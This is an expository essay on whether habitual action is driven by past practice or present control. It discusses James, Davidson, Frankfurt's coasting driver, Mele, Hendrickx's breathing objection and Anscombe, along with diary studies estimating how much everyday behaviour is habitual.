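# Habit, Will and Control: Whether Routine Action Is Driven by Past Effort or Present Direction

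## What it means for past effort or present direction to drive an action

A habit is a learned disposition to respond to a familiar situation in a set way without deliberating. Psychologists study habits because so much of everyday behavior depends on them. Philosophers study them because it is hard to say whether a habitual act is something a person does or something that merely happens to them. Both ask how much of a well-practiced act comes from what the person wants and notices now, and how much comes from practice, upbringing or an old decision.

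The psychologist William James guessed in 1899 that at least 99% of human activity was automatic and habitual. In their *Introduction* to a collection of papers on habitual action, Bermúdez and Felletti (2021) remark that habit would still be everywhere if James were wrong by half, yet contemporary philosophers of action have mostly neglected it. Bermúdez and Felletti blame the assumptions that habits are rigid and unresponsive to reasons, and that reasons are what explain actions.

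Stored effort is what remains in an agent from earlier deliberation, practice or training and shapes later behaviour. Present direction is steering during the action, which involves representing a goal, choosing means to it, monitoring progress and correcting course. Most routine acts involve some of each, so it helps to separate the two in an example.

### Locking the door

A woman leaving for work pulls the front door shut, finds the key with her thumb, turns it, tries the handle and walks off thinking about a meeting. Asking what drove this action means asking what started it, what carried it out, and what would have corrected or stopped it.

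On most mornings the click of the latch may be enough to start her hand towards the key. After a burglary next door, she may lock up because she has been thinking about burglars, while her fingers move exactly as before. Psychologists call how an act starts its instigation and how it is carried out its execution, and either can be habitual without the other. If her landlord fits a lock that turns the other way, the latch still prompts her by habit, but she now has to watch her hand. Even when both are habitual, an act can be open to correction. Suppose her son shouts from upstairs that he is still inside and has no key. If she stops with the key half turned, the act was open to revision all along, although she had neither decided to lock the door nor paid attention to locking it.

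Researchers tend to work on one of these parts at a time. According to the lecture notes *Motor Representation and The Problem of Action*, people who contrast habit with goal-directed choice usually treat an act such as operating a lever as a single unit and ask how the agent came to select it. People who study motor control take the selection for granted and ask how the agent prepares, performs and monitors the reach, the grasp and the pull, which constrain one another. The two lines of research can therefore reach different conclusions about the same act without contradicting each other.

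Past effort and present direction can also both contribute to the same action. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* (2021), a journal editorial, describes a proposal by Bernard Balleine and Amir Dezfouli that practice joins separate steps into one "chunk". A regular tea drinker chooses to make tea, then puts the teabag in the pot, pours the water and fills the cup without choosing each step separately. Her present desire for tea can explain why she began, while her years of practice explain why she doesn't need to think about the teabag.

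### What earlier effort leaves behind

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James compares habit to a lock, an example he took from the French writer Léon Dumont. A lock works more easily after some use, because at first the user needs extra force to overcome roughness in the mechanism. The person turning the key today still supplies all the force, but needs less of it because the metal has changed shape. This is a better comparison than the one implied by the phrase "stored effort", which suggests a reserve, like charge in a battery, that later acts draw down.

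James explained habit in living things the same way. He proposed that nervous tissue is plastic, meaning that outside influences can change its structure, but only gradually, because it also resists them. That would explain why a habit takes repetition to form and why it then lasts. He admitted that nobody could yet describe the physical change in any detail.

In people, the lasting structure takes several forms. One is an association between a situation and a response. On the usual account, described in *Differential influence of habit components on compulsive and problematic reward-seeking behavior* (2025), a response that has led to a desired outcome gains value, and the agent repeats it until the situation alone triggers it, regardless of the outcome's current value. Earlier experience can also leave an estimate of how good an act is, or a trait such as honesty. A decision leaves an intention.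 Douskos (2017), in *Habit and Intention*, sets out the common philosophical view that an intention about the future discourages further deliberation, rules out conflicting plans and prompts the agent to think about means. On this view, when the time comes, it causes or becomes an intention that starts and guides the act. A policy is an intention about the future that covers many occasions.

These residues make later acts easier or more likely, and either effect can occur without the other. James quotes a description of a beginner at the piano, who moves the hand, the forearm and even the head to press one key. With practice, a slighter impulse is enough, and it reaches only the finger. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) describes this saving as less need for effortful cognitive control. But a pianist who has mastered a piece won't necessarily play it whenever she passes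 a piano. A person with a policy of taking the stairs is more likely to take them on the first day, even though they are as tiring as ever.

The philosopher Fred Dretske, in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (2004), distinguished triggering causes from structuring causes, which helps to show how the past contributes to an action. When someone moves a computer mouse, the hand's movement is the triggering cause of the cursor's movement. The hardware and programming are structuring causes because they make the mouse's movement have that effect. Similarly, the latch's click triggers the woman's reach for her key. Her years of locking up are the structuring cause, since they explain why the click has that effect on her but not on a visitor.

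Some dispositions don't come from past effort. Owens (2017), in *Habitual agency*, mentions probing a gap in his teeth with his tongue, a routine he may have acquired by repetition without ever seeing any point in it. He excludes such routines and reserves the word "habit" for dispositions that a person acquires by repeatedly choosing to do the thing. But for psychologists, repetition in a stable setting is usually enough to make a disposition a habit.

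### The causal theory of action

Goal-directed behaviour depends on what the agent expects an act to bring about and on how much the agent wants that outcome now. An intention is a commitment to a plan of action, which can concern this moment or next year. Control is the capacity to keep behaviour on course and to change or stop it, and an agent can have that capacity without using it at every moment. (Harry Frankfurt's term for the control that makes a movement an action is guidance.)

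Most philosophers who ask what makes something an action begin from the agent's intentions. Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson held that an event is an action if it is intentional under some description. Someone who unintentionally alerts a burglar by turning on a light has acted, because she meant to turn on the light. Davidson's work also laid the groundwork for the causal theory that is now standard. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* states it, roughly, behaviour is an intentional action done for reasons if and only if the right mental states cause it in the right way. For Davidson, those states were a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. Later versions add intentions, which most philosophers of action no longer think can be reduced to beliefs and desires.

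The words "in the right way" exclude flukes. In Davidson's example, a climber intends to loosen his hold on a rope to be rid of the man hanging from it, and the intention so unnerves him that his hand slips. The right mental state caused the right movement, yet he did not let go intentionally. There is no generally accepted account of what is missing.

According to the theory, the woman turns the key because she wants the house secure and believes that turning the key will secure it. But she also seems to find the key and try the handle on purpose, and a separate mental state for each of these acts would require implausibly many mental states. There is also a conflict over causes, because many psychologists count the absence of a relevant intention among the marks of automatic behaviour, so an act seemingly cannot be both automatic and intentional. Yet Douskos points out that people usually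 have reasons for what they do from habit, know what those reasons are and answer for the results.

Defenders of the theory reply that the mental states need not be conscious. Practised patterns of movement, or motor schemata, can automatically fill in the details of a larger intention, and most skilled routine is part of some long-term plan. This seems right as an account of execution, and it removes most of the crowding. It is less convincing about acts that start without any intention. James's example is the man who takes out his latchkey on a friend's doorstep. No desire or belief of his makes sense of producing that key at that door; he does it because he habitually takes out his key at doors. Bermúdez and Felletti likewise allow that familiar cues can set off a habitual act with no intention in between. Douskos goes further and argues that even positing many unconscious intentions would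 leave central features of habitual behaviour unexplained.

Philosophers who accept this still disagree about how to classify such acts. Wayne Wu, who defends the standard theory, denies that they are intentional. Felletti's doctoral dissertation classifies habitual actions as non-intentional but controlled, which limits the causal theory to intentional action. This proposal usefully separates how an act began from whether the agent could still control it.

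Hornett (2023) argues in *The Force of Habit* that people can deliberate and still act out of habit, contrary to a common assumption. He discusses Douskos's example of Helen, who always stays at the same London hotel. She learns that others are cheaper, thinks it over and goes back because the place feels like home. Hornett does not find this example decisive and bases his argument on others. On his view, habit moves people through a feeling of familiarity, which reveals a reason for doing the usual thing. If he is right, stored effort sometimes works through present deliberation, by supplying one of the considerations the agent weighs.

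### James on habit and will

James explained habitual action as a chain of movements. In his example, an act consists of seven muscular contractions, A to G. A learner checks each one before going on to the next, and hesitates, compares and starts again. After enough practice, the mind need supply only "the command to start", which may be no more than the sight of a keyboard near the hand. The sensation that A produces then sets off B, the sensation of B sets off C, and so on until the chain ends and the person notices the result. Meanwhile, attention is free for other things. James repeats the conjuror Robert Houdin's report that he taught himself to read while juggling four balls, and that thirty years later, with hardly any practice in between, he could still read while juggling three.

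This picture allows for correction. The sensations that link the chain usually pass unnoticed, but they call attention back at once if they go wrong. A beginner on the violin whose bow starts to slip feels the slip and turns his attention back to his grip. The picture accounts less well for variation. Bermúdez and Felletti observe that people pick up a coffee cup slightly differently every time, adjusting reach and grip to where the cup stands, and do so entirely out of habit. A fixed chain would explain why the movements come in the right order, but not why they fit the cup's position each time.

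James thought people should leave as much of daily life as they could to habit, to free their higher powers for other work. He pitied the man who has to deliberate about lighting every cigar. Later in the same book, he described the proper work of the will as keeping a difficult idea in mind when attention tends to drift from it. A drinker facing a new temptation can always describe the drink as something else, such as a brand he ought to try or a way to mark Christmas Day. His effort goes into keeping in mind that this is being a drunkard and nothing else. James believed that if the drinker manages this, the right movements follow without further effort.

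James placed effort in the present, and in attention rather than in the muscles. He also held that the ability to make an effort depends on habit. People who often avoid effort lose that ability, and he advised doing some small unwelcome thing every day or two for practice. This makes it difficult to assume that the more an action owes to past effort, the less it owes to present effort, since a person may be able to hold firm by real effort today only because she has made such efforts before.

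### History and counterfactuals

Someone who says that an act was "just habit" may be making a historical claim about where the disposition came from, or a counterfactual claim about whether the behaviour would change if the goal or the circumstances did. De Houwer (2019), in *How Definitions of Habits Can Complicate Habit Research*, shows that scientific definitions draw on both. Some psychologists define habits by the repetition that produced them, others define them by the absence of any goal among their present causes, and many combine the two.

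The answers can differ. The woman may have locked her door every morning for twenty years and still leave it open, without deliberating, on the day the removal men come. Her behaviour then has a long history but is still fully sensitive to her purposes. The counterfactual question also has two parts, which concern how she locks the door and whether she locks it at all. She might adjust easily to a stiff key, to wearing gloves, or to using her left hand, and yet keep locking an empty house awaiting demolition. She would then still adapt how she locks the door to her circumstances, even though whether she locks it no longer depends on the goal that locking once served.

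Experimenters test for this by changing the goal, for example by making a reward unwanted (outcome devaluation), and seeing whether the behaviour changes. De Houwer argues that a change means a goal was very probably driving the behaviour, but that a lack of change is harder to interpret, because the manipulation may have been too weak, the study too small, or the goal the wrong one. The woman at the empty house, for example, may want peace of mind, which demolition makes no less valuable. But De Houwer also thinks that when further tests fail to support a proposed hidden goal, researchers should eventually accept that the behaviour is habitual.

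Asking her what drove her action is not a reliable way to find out. *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits* (2022) reports an online experiment on helping behavior, with 809 adults, and a study that followed the everyday coffee drinking of 112 American students. Habit strength predicted what people did at least as well as inner states such as mood did, but the participants' explanations stressed the inner states.

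Whether the act is the agent's own depends on which of the two questions one thinks matters. Pollard (2002), in *Habits in Action*, holds people responsible for habitual acts because those acts remain under their control, which is a claim about what they could have done differently. Owens looks to both the past and the present. He imagines Chris, who arrives at a beach where nearly everyone is naked and keeps his trunks on, thinking only that he doesn't go naked in public. Chris makes no judgement about what would be best on this beach, and to the extent that he acts from habit, he cannot decide what to do by making one. Owens still counts him as free, because Chris can judge whether the habit itself is a good one to have, and that judgement can determine whether he keeps acting from it. By that standard, it would matter more whether the woman would stop locking her door from habit if she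 came to think the habit a bad one than whether she would leave it unlocked on a morning when locking it was pointless.

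## A car coasting downhill: control without intervention

Pollard holds that people are responsible for their habits because they control them. He relies on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1978 idea that people can control a movement without doing anything to it. Frankfurt's example is a driver whose car is coasting downhill. Gravity alone moves the car, and the driver is content with its speed and direction, so he never touches the wheel or the brake. Frankfurt held that the driver still guides the car's movement because he is prepared to intervene if necessary and can do so more or less effectively.

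The example comes from Frankfurt's *The problem of action* (reprinted in 1988), which is about the difference between what people do and what merely happens to them. According to causal theories of action, the difference lies in what caused the movement. Frankfurt accepted that actions have causes, as other events do, but denied that a movement needs a particular kind of cause to be an action. If he was right, a habitual movement can be the agent's own doing even when no thought or wish of hers set it off, because what matters is her relation to the movement while it is happening.

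### Purposive behaviour

On Frankfurt's definition, behaviour is purposive when its course is subject to adjustments that compensate for interfering forces, and when whatever explains the interference does not also explain the adjustments. Suppose a rut throws the coasting car towards the verge and the far side of the rut knocks it straight again. The rut explains both the swerve and the recovery, so nothing was guiding the car. If the driver turns the wheel instead, the rut explains only the swerve, and the recovery comes from an independent mechanism. Frankfurt thought the car is guided as long as such a mechanism is ready to act, even if it never has to.

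The definition covers much that nobody would call action. When the light fades, a person's pupils widen, guided by something in the body but not by the person. So Frankfurt had to explain what guidance is and when it belongs to the agent rather than to "some local process going on within the agent's body". Aguilar (2020), in *The Standard Story of Action and the Problem of Agential Guidance*, thinks the difference is whether the agent participates as a whole, and complains that Frankfurt was vague about how this works. He mentions anarchic hand syndrome, in which a patient's hand seems to guide complex actions that the patient does not own, so guidance can evidently be quite sophisticated without being the agent's.

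Frankfurt also argued that guidance does not require intentions. The lecture slides *Frankfurt's Argument from Spiders* present his argument, which starts from the contrast between what spiders do and what merely happens to them. The same contrast exists in human lives. Spiders have no intentions and do not deliberate, so intentions cannot explain the contrast in spiders, and therefore they cannot explain it in people either. A causal theorist will probably deny that the contrast is the same, since a spider spinning a web and a citizen casting a vote might count as agents for different reasons. Still, the argument is awkward for anyone who defines all action, including the absent-minded kind, by intention.

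### The climber's slip

Guidance appealed to philosophers largely because causal theories had trouble with deviant causal chains, in which the right mental states cause the right movement in the wrong way. The standard case is Davidson's climber, whose hand slips because the thought of dropping his companion unnerves him. His desire and belief give him a reason to let go and also cause his hand to slip, so he meets every condition of the simple causal theory even though he never chose to let go.

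Davidson did not think he could repair the theory. In *Essays on Actions and Events*, Davidson (2001) recalls that a footnote in his first paper on the subject expressed hope for a statement of sufficient conditions for intentional action. He had given up that hope by the time he wrote his paper with the climber example.

Others kept trying, but Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, argues that they failed. In one of his examples, a man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the shot wakes a herd of wild pigs, which trample her to death. He intended to kill her and his intention caused her death, yet he did not kill her intentionally. Alfred Mele and Paul Moser exclude such cases by requiring that events follow the plan contained in the intention, such as killing her with a bullet to the chest. Di Nucci replies that a different accident can still fit that plan. The bullet might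 hit her bullet-proof vest and knock her onto a knife. Adding more detail to the plan soon makes it too detailed for anyone to have had in mind.

Markus Schlosser proposed instead that the mental states must cause the movement in virtue of their content, and that the climber's nervousness breaks the connection because it has no content. Di Nucci answers that content matters at every step. The thought of killing a companion unnerves a decent person, whereas the thought of a drink after the climb would not. So the content makes a difference, though Di Nucci admits that it is not the same kind of difference as when someone boils a kettle because he wants tea. His own, simpler diagnosis is that the shooter cannot control the pigs and the climber has lost control of his hands.

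Frankfurt thought that any theory concerned only with earlier causes would face such cases. The theory allows the agent's mental states to vanish the moment the movement begins. But people who are acting are, in his phrase, "in touch with" their bodies' movements throughout. He added that, on a causal theory, people could know they were acting only by working out what had caused their movements, whereas they seem to know it from what is happening now.

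An obvious reply, given in the lecture slides *Frankfurt's Further Objections to Causal Theories of Action*, is that an intention can continue to affect an action after it has started. A woman swimming the Channel keeps swimming because she still intends to get across. If she drops the intention, she climbs into the boat. Frankfurt's criticism is therefore strongest against theories on which mental states only start an action.

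### What the agent must be able to do

Several philosophers have developed Frankfurt's idea that an agent can act without intervening. Malte Hendrickx criticises their theories in *Agentially Controlled Action* and calls them "mere capacity views". On his reading, Frankfurt's own version holds that a movement is an action if and only if the agent could intervene to make success more likely whenever something threatened it.

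Zhu, in *Passive action and causalism* (2004), applies the idea to emotional behaviour. Fans who leap up and cheer when their team wins do not start cheering intentionally and never need to correct it, but they can monitor what they are doing and step in. Zhu describes action as a relation of guidance and control between an agent and his movements. He thinks this relation depends on structures in the agent and what those structures do, and he sees no need for a special power by which agents cause things.

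Helen Steward drops the reference to success and holds that agents act when they settle whether and how their bodies move. In a passage Hendrickx quotes, she says that when she dances, her movements may not be the ones she would have liked to make, and she need not consciously supervise their details. They are hers because she could have stopped, reversed or altered them at any instant. Her account fits bad dancing better than Frankfurt's does, because a dancer who has no hope of getting a step right can still stop.

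On Yair Levy's more exact version of the condition, someone is performing an action at a given time if and only if she then has both the capacity and the opportunity to stop the movements intentionally and to continue them intentionally. Most theorists try to explain intentional action in terms of something simpler, but Levy treats it as basic and uses it to explain lesser kinds of action, such as absent-minded walking and the habitual brushing of teeth. The exactness of his condition creates a problem, because some actions are too fast for anyone to stop. Aguilar treats these "ballistic" actions as an exception to Frankfurt's claims about guidance, but Levy's definition seems to allow no exceptions, so a boxer's punch would cease to be an action just before it landed.

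These differences matter if the driver's steering jams while his brakes still work. He can no longer correct the car's course if it drifts, so by Frankfurt's test he has lost much of his guidance. But he can still stop the car, and that power is a large part of what Steward and Levy require.

To explain the narrower class of intentional actions, Di Nucci adds the condition that the agent could reasonably be expected to know, or find out, what she is doing under the relevant description. Suppose a man calls back an unfamiliar number on his phone and reaches a friend, who got the number only yesterday. He has not called his friend intentionally. If he had recognised the number, the same finger movements would have been an intentional call to his friend. The condition lets Di Nucci distinguish the two calls without saying that an intention caused either.

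### Does an intention keep the car coasting?

Alfred Mele defends the causal theory in *Passive Action*, a chapter in Holmström-Hintikka and Tuomela's collection *Contemporary Action Theory* (1997). He begins with Peter, a student who wakes on a sled speeding down a snowy hill. His future fraternity brothers have pushed the sled off as a prank. Peter decides to lie still and pretend to be asleep, though he is ready to take control if he meets a log. The push started the ride, but once Peter is awake, his decision to let it continue seems to be one of the reasons it does.

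Mele also says that the coasting driver, whom he calls Al, could not be satisfied with the car's course unless he wanted or intended something about it. If Al is coasting to save petrol, it is natural to say that he coasts because he wants to, and Mele takes this "because" to be causal. Al's intention sustains the coasting without having to push the car, much as a golfer's intention to play a nine-iron shot sustains her swing. If she decides halfway through her backswing that an eight iron would be better, she stops.

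Mele then removes the readiness to intervene but keeps the intention. In one version, a mind-reading demon would paralyse Al if he decided to intervene. Al never does, so the demon does nothing. Al seems to be coasting on purpose even though he could not have intervened effectively. In another version, a reckless Al has decided to keep coasting whatever happens. He isn't prepared to intervene, but he too is coasting on purpose. The demon case is particularly awkward for Frankfurt because he used a similar device in 1969 to argue that people can be responsible for acts they could not have avoided.

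If Al becomes paralysed halfway down, the car rolls on exactly as before, but Mele thinks Al is no longer coasting intentionally, because his intention no longer sustains the movement "in the right way". In a footnote, Mele imagines a demon who keeps Al paralysed for exactly as long as Al intends to coast. The intention then sustains the coasting, but only by sustaining the paralysis. So the appeal to sustaining causes deals with intentions that vanish too early, but the old problem of deviance remains in the phrase "in the right way".

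John Bishop has tried to say what sustaining involves. In Aguilar's account of his model, by forming an intention an agent sets up a temporary servosystem in her motor system. A servosystem uses feedback to keep its output on target, as a thermostat does. Bishop requires that the movement match the content of the intention, that the intention keep influencing the movement while it lasts, and that feedback allow for corrections. Aguilar asks what receives the feedback. A single intention cannot process information, and if some part of the servosystem does, the same question arises about that part. Bishop also mentions the agent's "central mental processes", but he doesn't explain them. Without an explanation, they look rather like an unanalysed agent controlling the movement, which causal theorists hoped to do without. Aguilar is still optimistic about finding a causal account.

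Zhu replies to Mele that "Al coasts because he wants to" need not be a causal claim, since some philosophers think explanations by reasons are not causal. He agrees that a golfer who abandons her intention is no longer intentionally playing a nine-iron shot. But he thinks this follows from what it is to play such a shot intentionally, and would be true even if her arms kept moving. According to Hendrickx, Zhu also argued that a standing intention might make actions like the driver's less likely to succeed.

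Di Nucci adds that Mele has shown only that Al might have an intention to coast, when he needs to show that Al must have one. Perhaps Al just intends to get home and, since coasting doesn't prevent this, leaves the car alone. In that case he has no intention against coasting, but the lack of an intention is not a mental state that could cause anything. Di Nucci also draws on Carolina Sartorio, who argues in her work on omissions that a bystander who lets a child drown fails to jump in because he did not form an intention to jump in, not because he formed an intention to stay out. Perhaps Al likewise leaves the brake alone because he hasn't formed an intention to use it.

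The point about getting home is an objection to Davidson's version of the theory, which requires the agent to have a belief about the very act in question. It is a weaker objection to Mele's view, because an intention to get home could sustain the coasting. Mele thinks that some relevant intention must be at work but denies that people must specifically intend everything they do intentionally.

### The objection from breathing

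Hendrickx's main objection to capacity views concerns breathing, which usually needs no help from the person but which people can take over almost whenever they like. Sensors in the brainstem and near major arteries respond to blood chemistry, chiefly carbon dioxide. When that chemistry departs too far from what the body needs, a respiratory centre in the brainstem changes the depth and rhythm of breathing through the diaphragm and the muscles of the ribs and abdomen. People can also breathe deliberately, to show impatience or to steady themselves before a speech. The motor cortex then helps to produce the breath, but it generally uses the same muscles and sometimes relies on the same sensors, as when a runner feels out of breath and takes deeper breaths to recover.

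Passive breathing appears to meet all the conditions that capacity theorists set. When it fails to supply enough oxygen, the person usually notices and can step in, as Frankfurt requires. She can stop and continue it, as Levy requires, and she can reasonably be expected to know that she is breathing, as Di Nucci requires. Yet philosophers on both sides treat passive breathing as a standard example of something that is not an action. The same is true of much of our blinking, swallowing and keeping upright. The example of the pupils hides this problem because people cannot directly widen their pupils at will, whereas they can take over control of their breathing from the body.

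Mele had made a related point about breathing in 1997. While thinking about actions, he formed the intention that his breathing continue, and he could have stopped it. But if his breathing went on as normal, unaffected by the intention, it did not become something he was doing.

A capacity theorist could accept that passive breathing is an action, but Hendrickx thinks the consequences are unacceptable. A sleeper who has trouble breathing may wake and take over, so people might count as acting all night. Someone who has nearly drowned may temporarily lose the ability to control her breathing, and the theorist would have to call this a pause in an action that had otherwise lasted since her childhood.

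Di Nucci and Levy have suggested that control over automatic movements such as blinking is too limited to count, since people can hold off blinking for a while but not forever. Hendrickx replies that nobody can hold an arm up indefinitely either, and raising an arm is an action. He adds that some automatic movements have no such limit. Patients with phagophobia, a fear of swallowing, avoid swallowing for long stretches, and he supposes that a determined person could control her posture permanently. This is thin evidence for permanent control, because the patients' avoidance is only prolonged and the claim about posture is a guess. A more serious problem with Di Nucci and Levy's suggestion is that a person's inability to hold her breath for an hour doesn't show that she lacks control over a particular breath, and the question is whether that particular breath is an action.

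A theorist could also say that a deliberate breath replaces a passive breath instead of correcting it, so the person never had the power to guide the passive one. But the two can have the same goal and use the same information and muscles. They differ in where the commands come from, and a theorist who appeals to that difference is again explaining action by its causes. Requiring awareness of the power to intervene doesn't help either. Drivers change gear without thinking about how they would correct a slip, so requiring conscious awareness is too strict. If it is enough that the awareness would come when needed, passive breathing again meets the requirement.

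Frankfurt might reply that a local process already guides passive breathing, whereas only the driver guides the car. This reply is more promising, because he always said that guidance had to belong to the agent. But practised movements also depend on local processes. A typist's motor system adjusts her fingers without her noticing, and if that meant her movements were not actions, many skilled habits would not be actions either. Frankfurt would have to explain why some mechanisms in the body carry out the agent's guidance while others merely operate inside her.

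### Small interventions

Hendrickx concludes that agents control a movement only if they actually influence it while it is happening. Their interventions may be small and frequent and need not involve any visible movement. He calls theories that require this influence causal control views. Unlike the simple causal theory, they concern causes that act during the movement as well as before it.

He draws on three philosophers. Wayne Wu argues that acting always requires selecting among possibilities, such as which hand and which grip to use for a glass of water, and that attention makes this selection possible throughout the act. Denis Buehler connects control with the executive system, and thinks its work counts as the agent's because it coordinates other psychological systems. His *Guidance of Visual Attention* uses psychological research on attention to address Frankfurt's problem directly.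 Chandra Sripada describes control as a series of rapid decisions, each taking a few hundred milliseconds. Their theories differ. Buehler, for example, does not share Wu's view that attention is necessary for controlled action.

The proposal accounts well for breathing. Cortical activity continues throughout a deliberate breath, and Hendrickx thinks people cannot attend to their breathing without taking it over. The proposal also explains the case of the climber, whose panic prevents his decisions from affecting his grip.

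The coasting driver is harder to explain. Hendrickx argues that she only seems idle. She attends to the car's speed and direction and keeps deciding to leave the controls alone. If she closed her eyes or got lost in thought about an argument at work, he says, she would no longer be in control and would not be acting. But Hendrickx set out to show that agents must intervene in a movement to control it, and this driver's watching leaves the car moving exactly as gravity moves it. His description does show that staying ready to intervene can take continuous mental work. A capacity theorist can agree, since a driver who isn't watching the road may be unable to intervene in time.

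### An arm that someone else moves

A critic in the tradition of Elizabeth Anscombe raises a different counterexample to guidance theories, in which a physiotherapist gently moves a patient's arm up and down. The patient could stop the movement at any moment, so on the basic capacity view the patient is moving her arm. Adding that she intends the arm to move doesn't help, because the physiotherapist is still the one moving it. Di Nucci's condition doesn't help either, since the patient knows what is happening. The example is also a problem for Hendrickx's treatment of the driver, because a patient who watches her arm and keeps deciding not to resist is doing much the same thing as the attentive driver, with the physiotherapist in place of gravity.

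Frankfurt objected that causal theorists locate the difference between actions and mere happenings in an action's history, outside the action itself. The critic also argues that this objection applies to Frankfurt's own account, because a mechanism that is only there to intervene if something goes wrong is outside the action too.

On Anscombe's account, people who act intentionally know what they are doing and why without observing themselves. A woman knows that she is crossing the street to reach the supermarket, and that she is going there to buy groceries. This practical knowledge is present in the action and gives it its structure of means and ends, rather than being an earlier event that sets the action off. The patient, by contrast, learns from sensation and observation that her arm is going up.

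The account also handles Kevin Falvey's example better than Di Nucci's condition does. A man means to make Irish Breakfast tea but is spooning Darjeeling into the pot. If the tins are clearly labelled, he could be expected to find out, and he could stop immediately, so Di Nucci seems committed to saying that he is making Darjeeling intentionally. But when the man does find out, he discovers that he has made a mistake.

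Anscombe's account explains why the patient is not raising her own arm. She may still be doing something, namely letting the physiotherapist move it so that her shoulder will heal, and she can know this without observation. The driver seems to be in a similar position. Gravity moves the car, and he lets it because he wants to get home. Much of the disagreement about whether he is acting may come from confusing the car's movement with his letting it continue.

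### When a habit runs smoothly

Suppose the woman from the first section locks her front door, the key turns easily, and she walks off thinking about her meeting. For Frankfurt and Zhu, locking the door is as much her own action as it would have been if the key had jammed, provided she was ready to deal with a problem. Her years of practice might explain every movement she makes, while her present direction is only her readiness to correct them. Steward and Levy require less readiness. For them, it is enough that she could interrupt her routine, even if she never would. Di Nucci would also call her action intentional, because she can be expected to know that she is locking the door.

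Mele requires something that actually plays a causal role. The woman's intention to leave the house secure might be enough, even if she never thinks about it while she turns the key. Whether she also acts for a reason is a further question. Mele allows that desires people do not notice can sustain what they do. In one of his examples, Ann is so absorbed in a book that she doesn't know she is rocking in her chair. He suggests that a desire to rock may be keeping her going, in which case she is rocking on purpose. An Anscombean would disagree, because Ann does not know what she is doing. The woman at the door is an easier case for an Anscombean because, if asked why she was turning the key, she could say at once that she was locking up.

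Hendrickx's view is the hardest to apply. If the woman is thinking only about her meeting, she resembles the driver who is thinking about an argument at work, and it seems to follow that she is not acting until a stiff key brings her attention back. That is difficult to accept, because people do many things while thinking about something else and take responsibility for them. Hendrickx could reply that the woman is still making rapid decisions about the key without noticing them. Whether she is making them depends on what her attention and executive system are doing during the routine, which we cannot determine just from the fact that she would have coped with a stiff key.

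## The usual route home: habits in ordinary life

A man drives home from work the same way every day. At one set of traffic lights he goes straight on, because he wants to get home and that is the quickest way. One day he has promised to collect a prescription, which means turning right at the lights. He reaches them thinking about a row at work, goes straight on as usual, and remembers the prescription as he parks outside his house.

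He drove much the same on the Thursday as on any other day. He braked for a cyclist, stopped at red lights and kept his distance from the van in front. A passenger who knew nothing about the prescription would not have noticed anything wrong. Psychologists have tried to measure how often people act out of habit and how often their habits match what they intend to do. Philosophers disagree about whether driving straight on was the man's own doing, and some of their theories treat the Thursday differently from an ordinary day.

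### How much of daily life is habitual

Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *How habitual is everyday life?*, texted 105 adults in the UK and Australia six times a day for seven days. Each time, participants reported what they were doing, how automatically they had started it, how automatically they were carrying it out, and whether they had intended to do it. Of the reported behaviours, 65% were started out of habit, 88% were carried out habitually, and 76% matched an intention.

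The figure of 88% is less surprising given that, according to the website Silicon Canals, the researchers counted a behaviour as habitually executed if habit smoothed any part of it. Even jogging along an unfamiliar route while watching for the next turn would qualify, because the jogger doesn't have to think about moving her legs. By that standard, William James's guess of at least 99% seems reasonable. But slips and successes both meet the standard. If the man had remembered the prescription and turned right, he would have worked the pedals and the wheel just as automatically.

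The 65% is more relevant to what happened at the lights, because it concerns how people came to do one thing instead of another. It is well above the older estimates in *Habits in Everyday Life* (Wood, Quinn and Kashy, 2002). Texas undergraduates were given watches that chimed every hour, and they filled in a diary at each chime. In one study, 70 students recorded a single activity each time, and 35% of the activities were habits. In another, 209 students recorded everything they were doing, and the figure rose to 43%. The researchers had expected a rise, since people asked for only one activity tend to name the one that needs their attention.

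The two teams defined habit differently. Wood and colleagues counted an activity as a habit if the student did it almost every day, usually in the same place. Rebar and colleagues asked how automatic it was and didn't separately track how often people had done it before. A student who has to force herself to sit down at the same desk every evening has a habit by Wood's standard but not by Rebar's. Someone who ducks without thinking when a ball flies towards him is acting from habit by Rebar's standard, even if he hasn't ducked for years. The difference between 43% and 65% is therefore not evidence that people rely on habit more than they did in 2002.

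The students also recorded their thoughts in the diaries. In the larger study, they were thinking about something else during 51% of habitual activities and 36% of other activities. One student, for example, was driving home while thinking about a maths test. Yet students were thinking about what they were doing during 44% of their habitual activities, so Wood and colleagues concluded that people monitor their habits sporadically rather than not thinking about them at all. These findings make it harder to accept Hendrickx's claim that a driver who gets lost in thought is no longer acting, because the claim would apply to much of ordinary life. They don't refute him, since he thinks control consists of small, unnoticed decisions, which a diary can't record.

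### Do habits take people where they mean to go?

The University of Surrey's press release *Our actions are dictated by “autopilot”, not choice, finds new study* (2025) reports that 46% of all behaviours in the study were both triggered by habit and in line with intentions. If 65% were triggered by habit, then about 71% of those were intended (46 out of 65). Another 30% of all behaviours were intended but not triggered by habit, so people intended about 86% of the behaviours that habit did not trigger (30 out of 35).

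The published figures are slightly inconsistent. Silicon Canals reports that 17% of behaviours were habitual but not intended. Adding the 46% that were both habitual and intended makes 63%, not 65%. If 63% is the right total, people intended 73% of habitual behaviours and 81% of the rest. Either way, they intended most of what they started out of habit, but a larger share of what they started in other ways.

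We cannot conclude that habit causes people to depart from their intentions. People may tend to start work deliberately and pick up their phones out of habit, and picking up a phone is less likely than starting work to be part of a plan, whatever prompts it. A match between habit and intention also doesn't show that the intention had any effect. On an ordinary day, the man's route takes him where he wants to go, but what happened on the Thursday shows that he might have taken it whatever he intended.

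*Habits and Goals in Human Behavior* (Wood, Mazar and Neal, 2021) calls habits like this "goal aligned". A woman's habit of putting on her seatbelt serves her goal of staying safe, but that goal need not be active, even unconsciously, each time she reaches for the belt. Her past goals may still explain why she has the habit. *Most of your actions are driven by habit, not thought* (Rebar, 2025) suggests that people's habits often match their goals because people wouldn't make the effort to repeat an action that served no purpose.

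The percentages themselves also call for caution. McLaurin, Gardner and colleagues (2024), in *Do people rely more on habits when sleepy?*, analysed what are evidently the same 3,755 reports. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether they had decided "automatically" and "without thinking" to do something. The average was 4.34, close to the middle of the scale, so the headline figure of 65% must depend a good deal on where the researchers drew the line between habitual and non-habitual.

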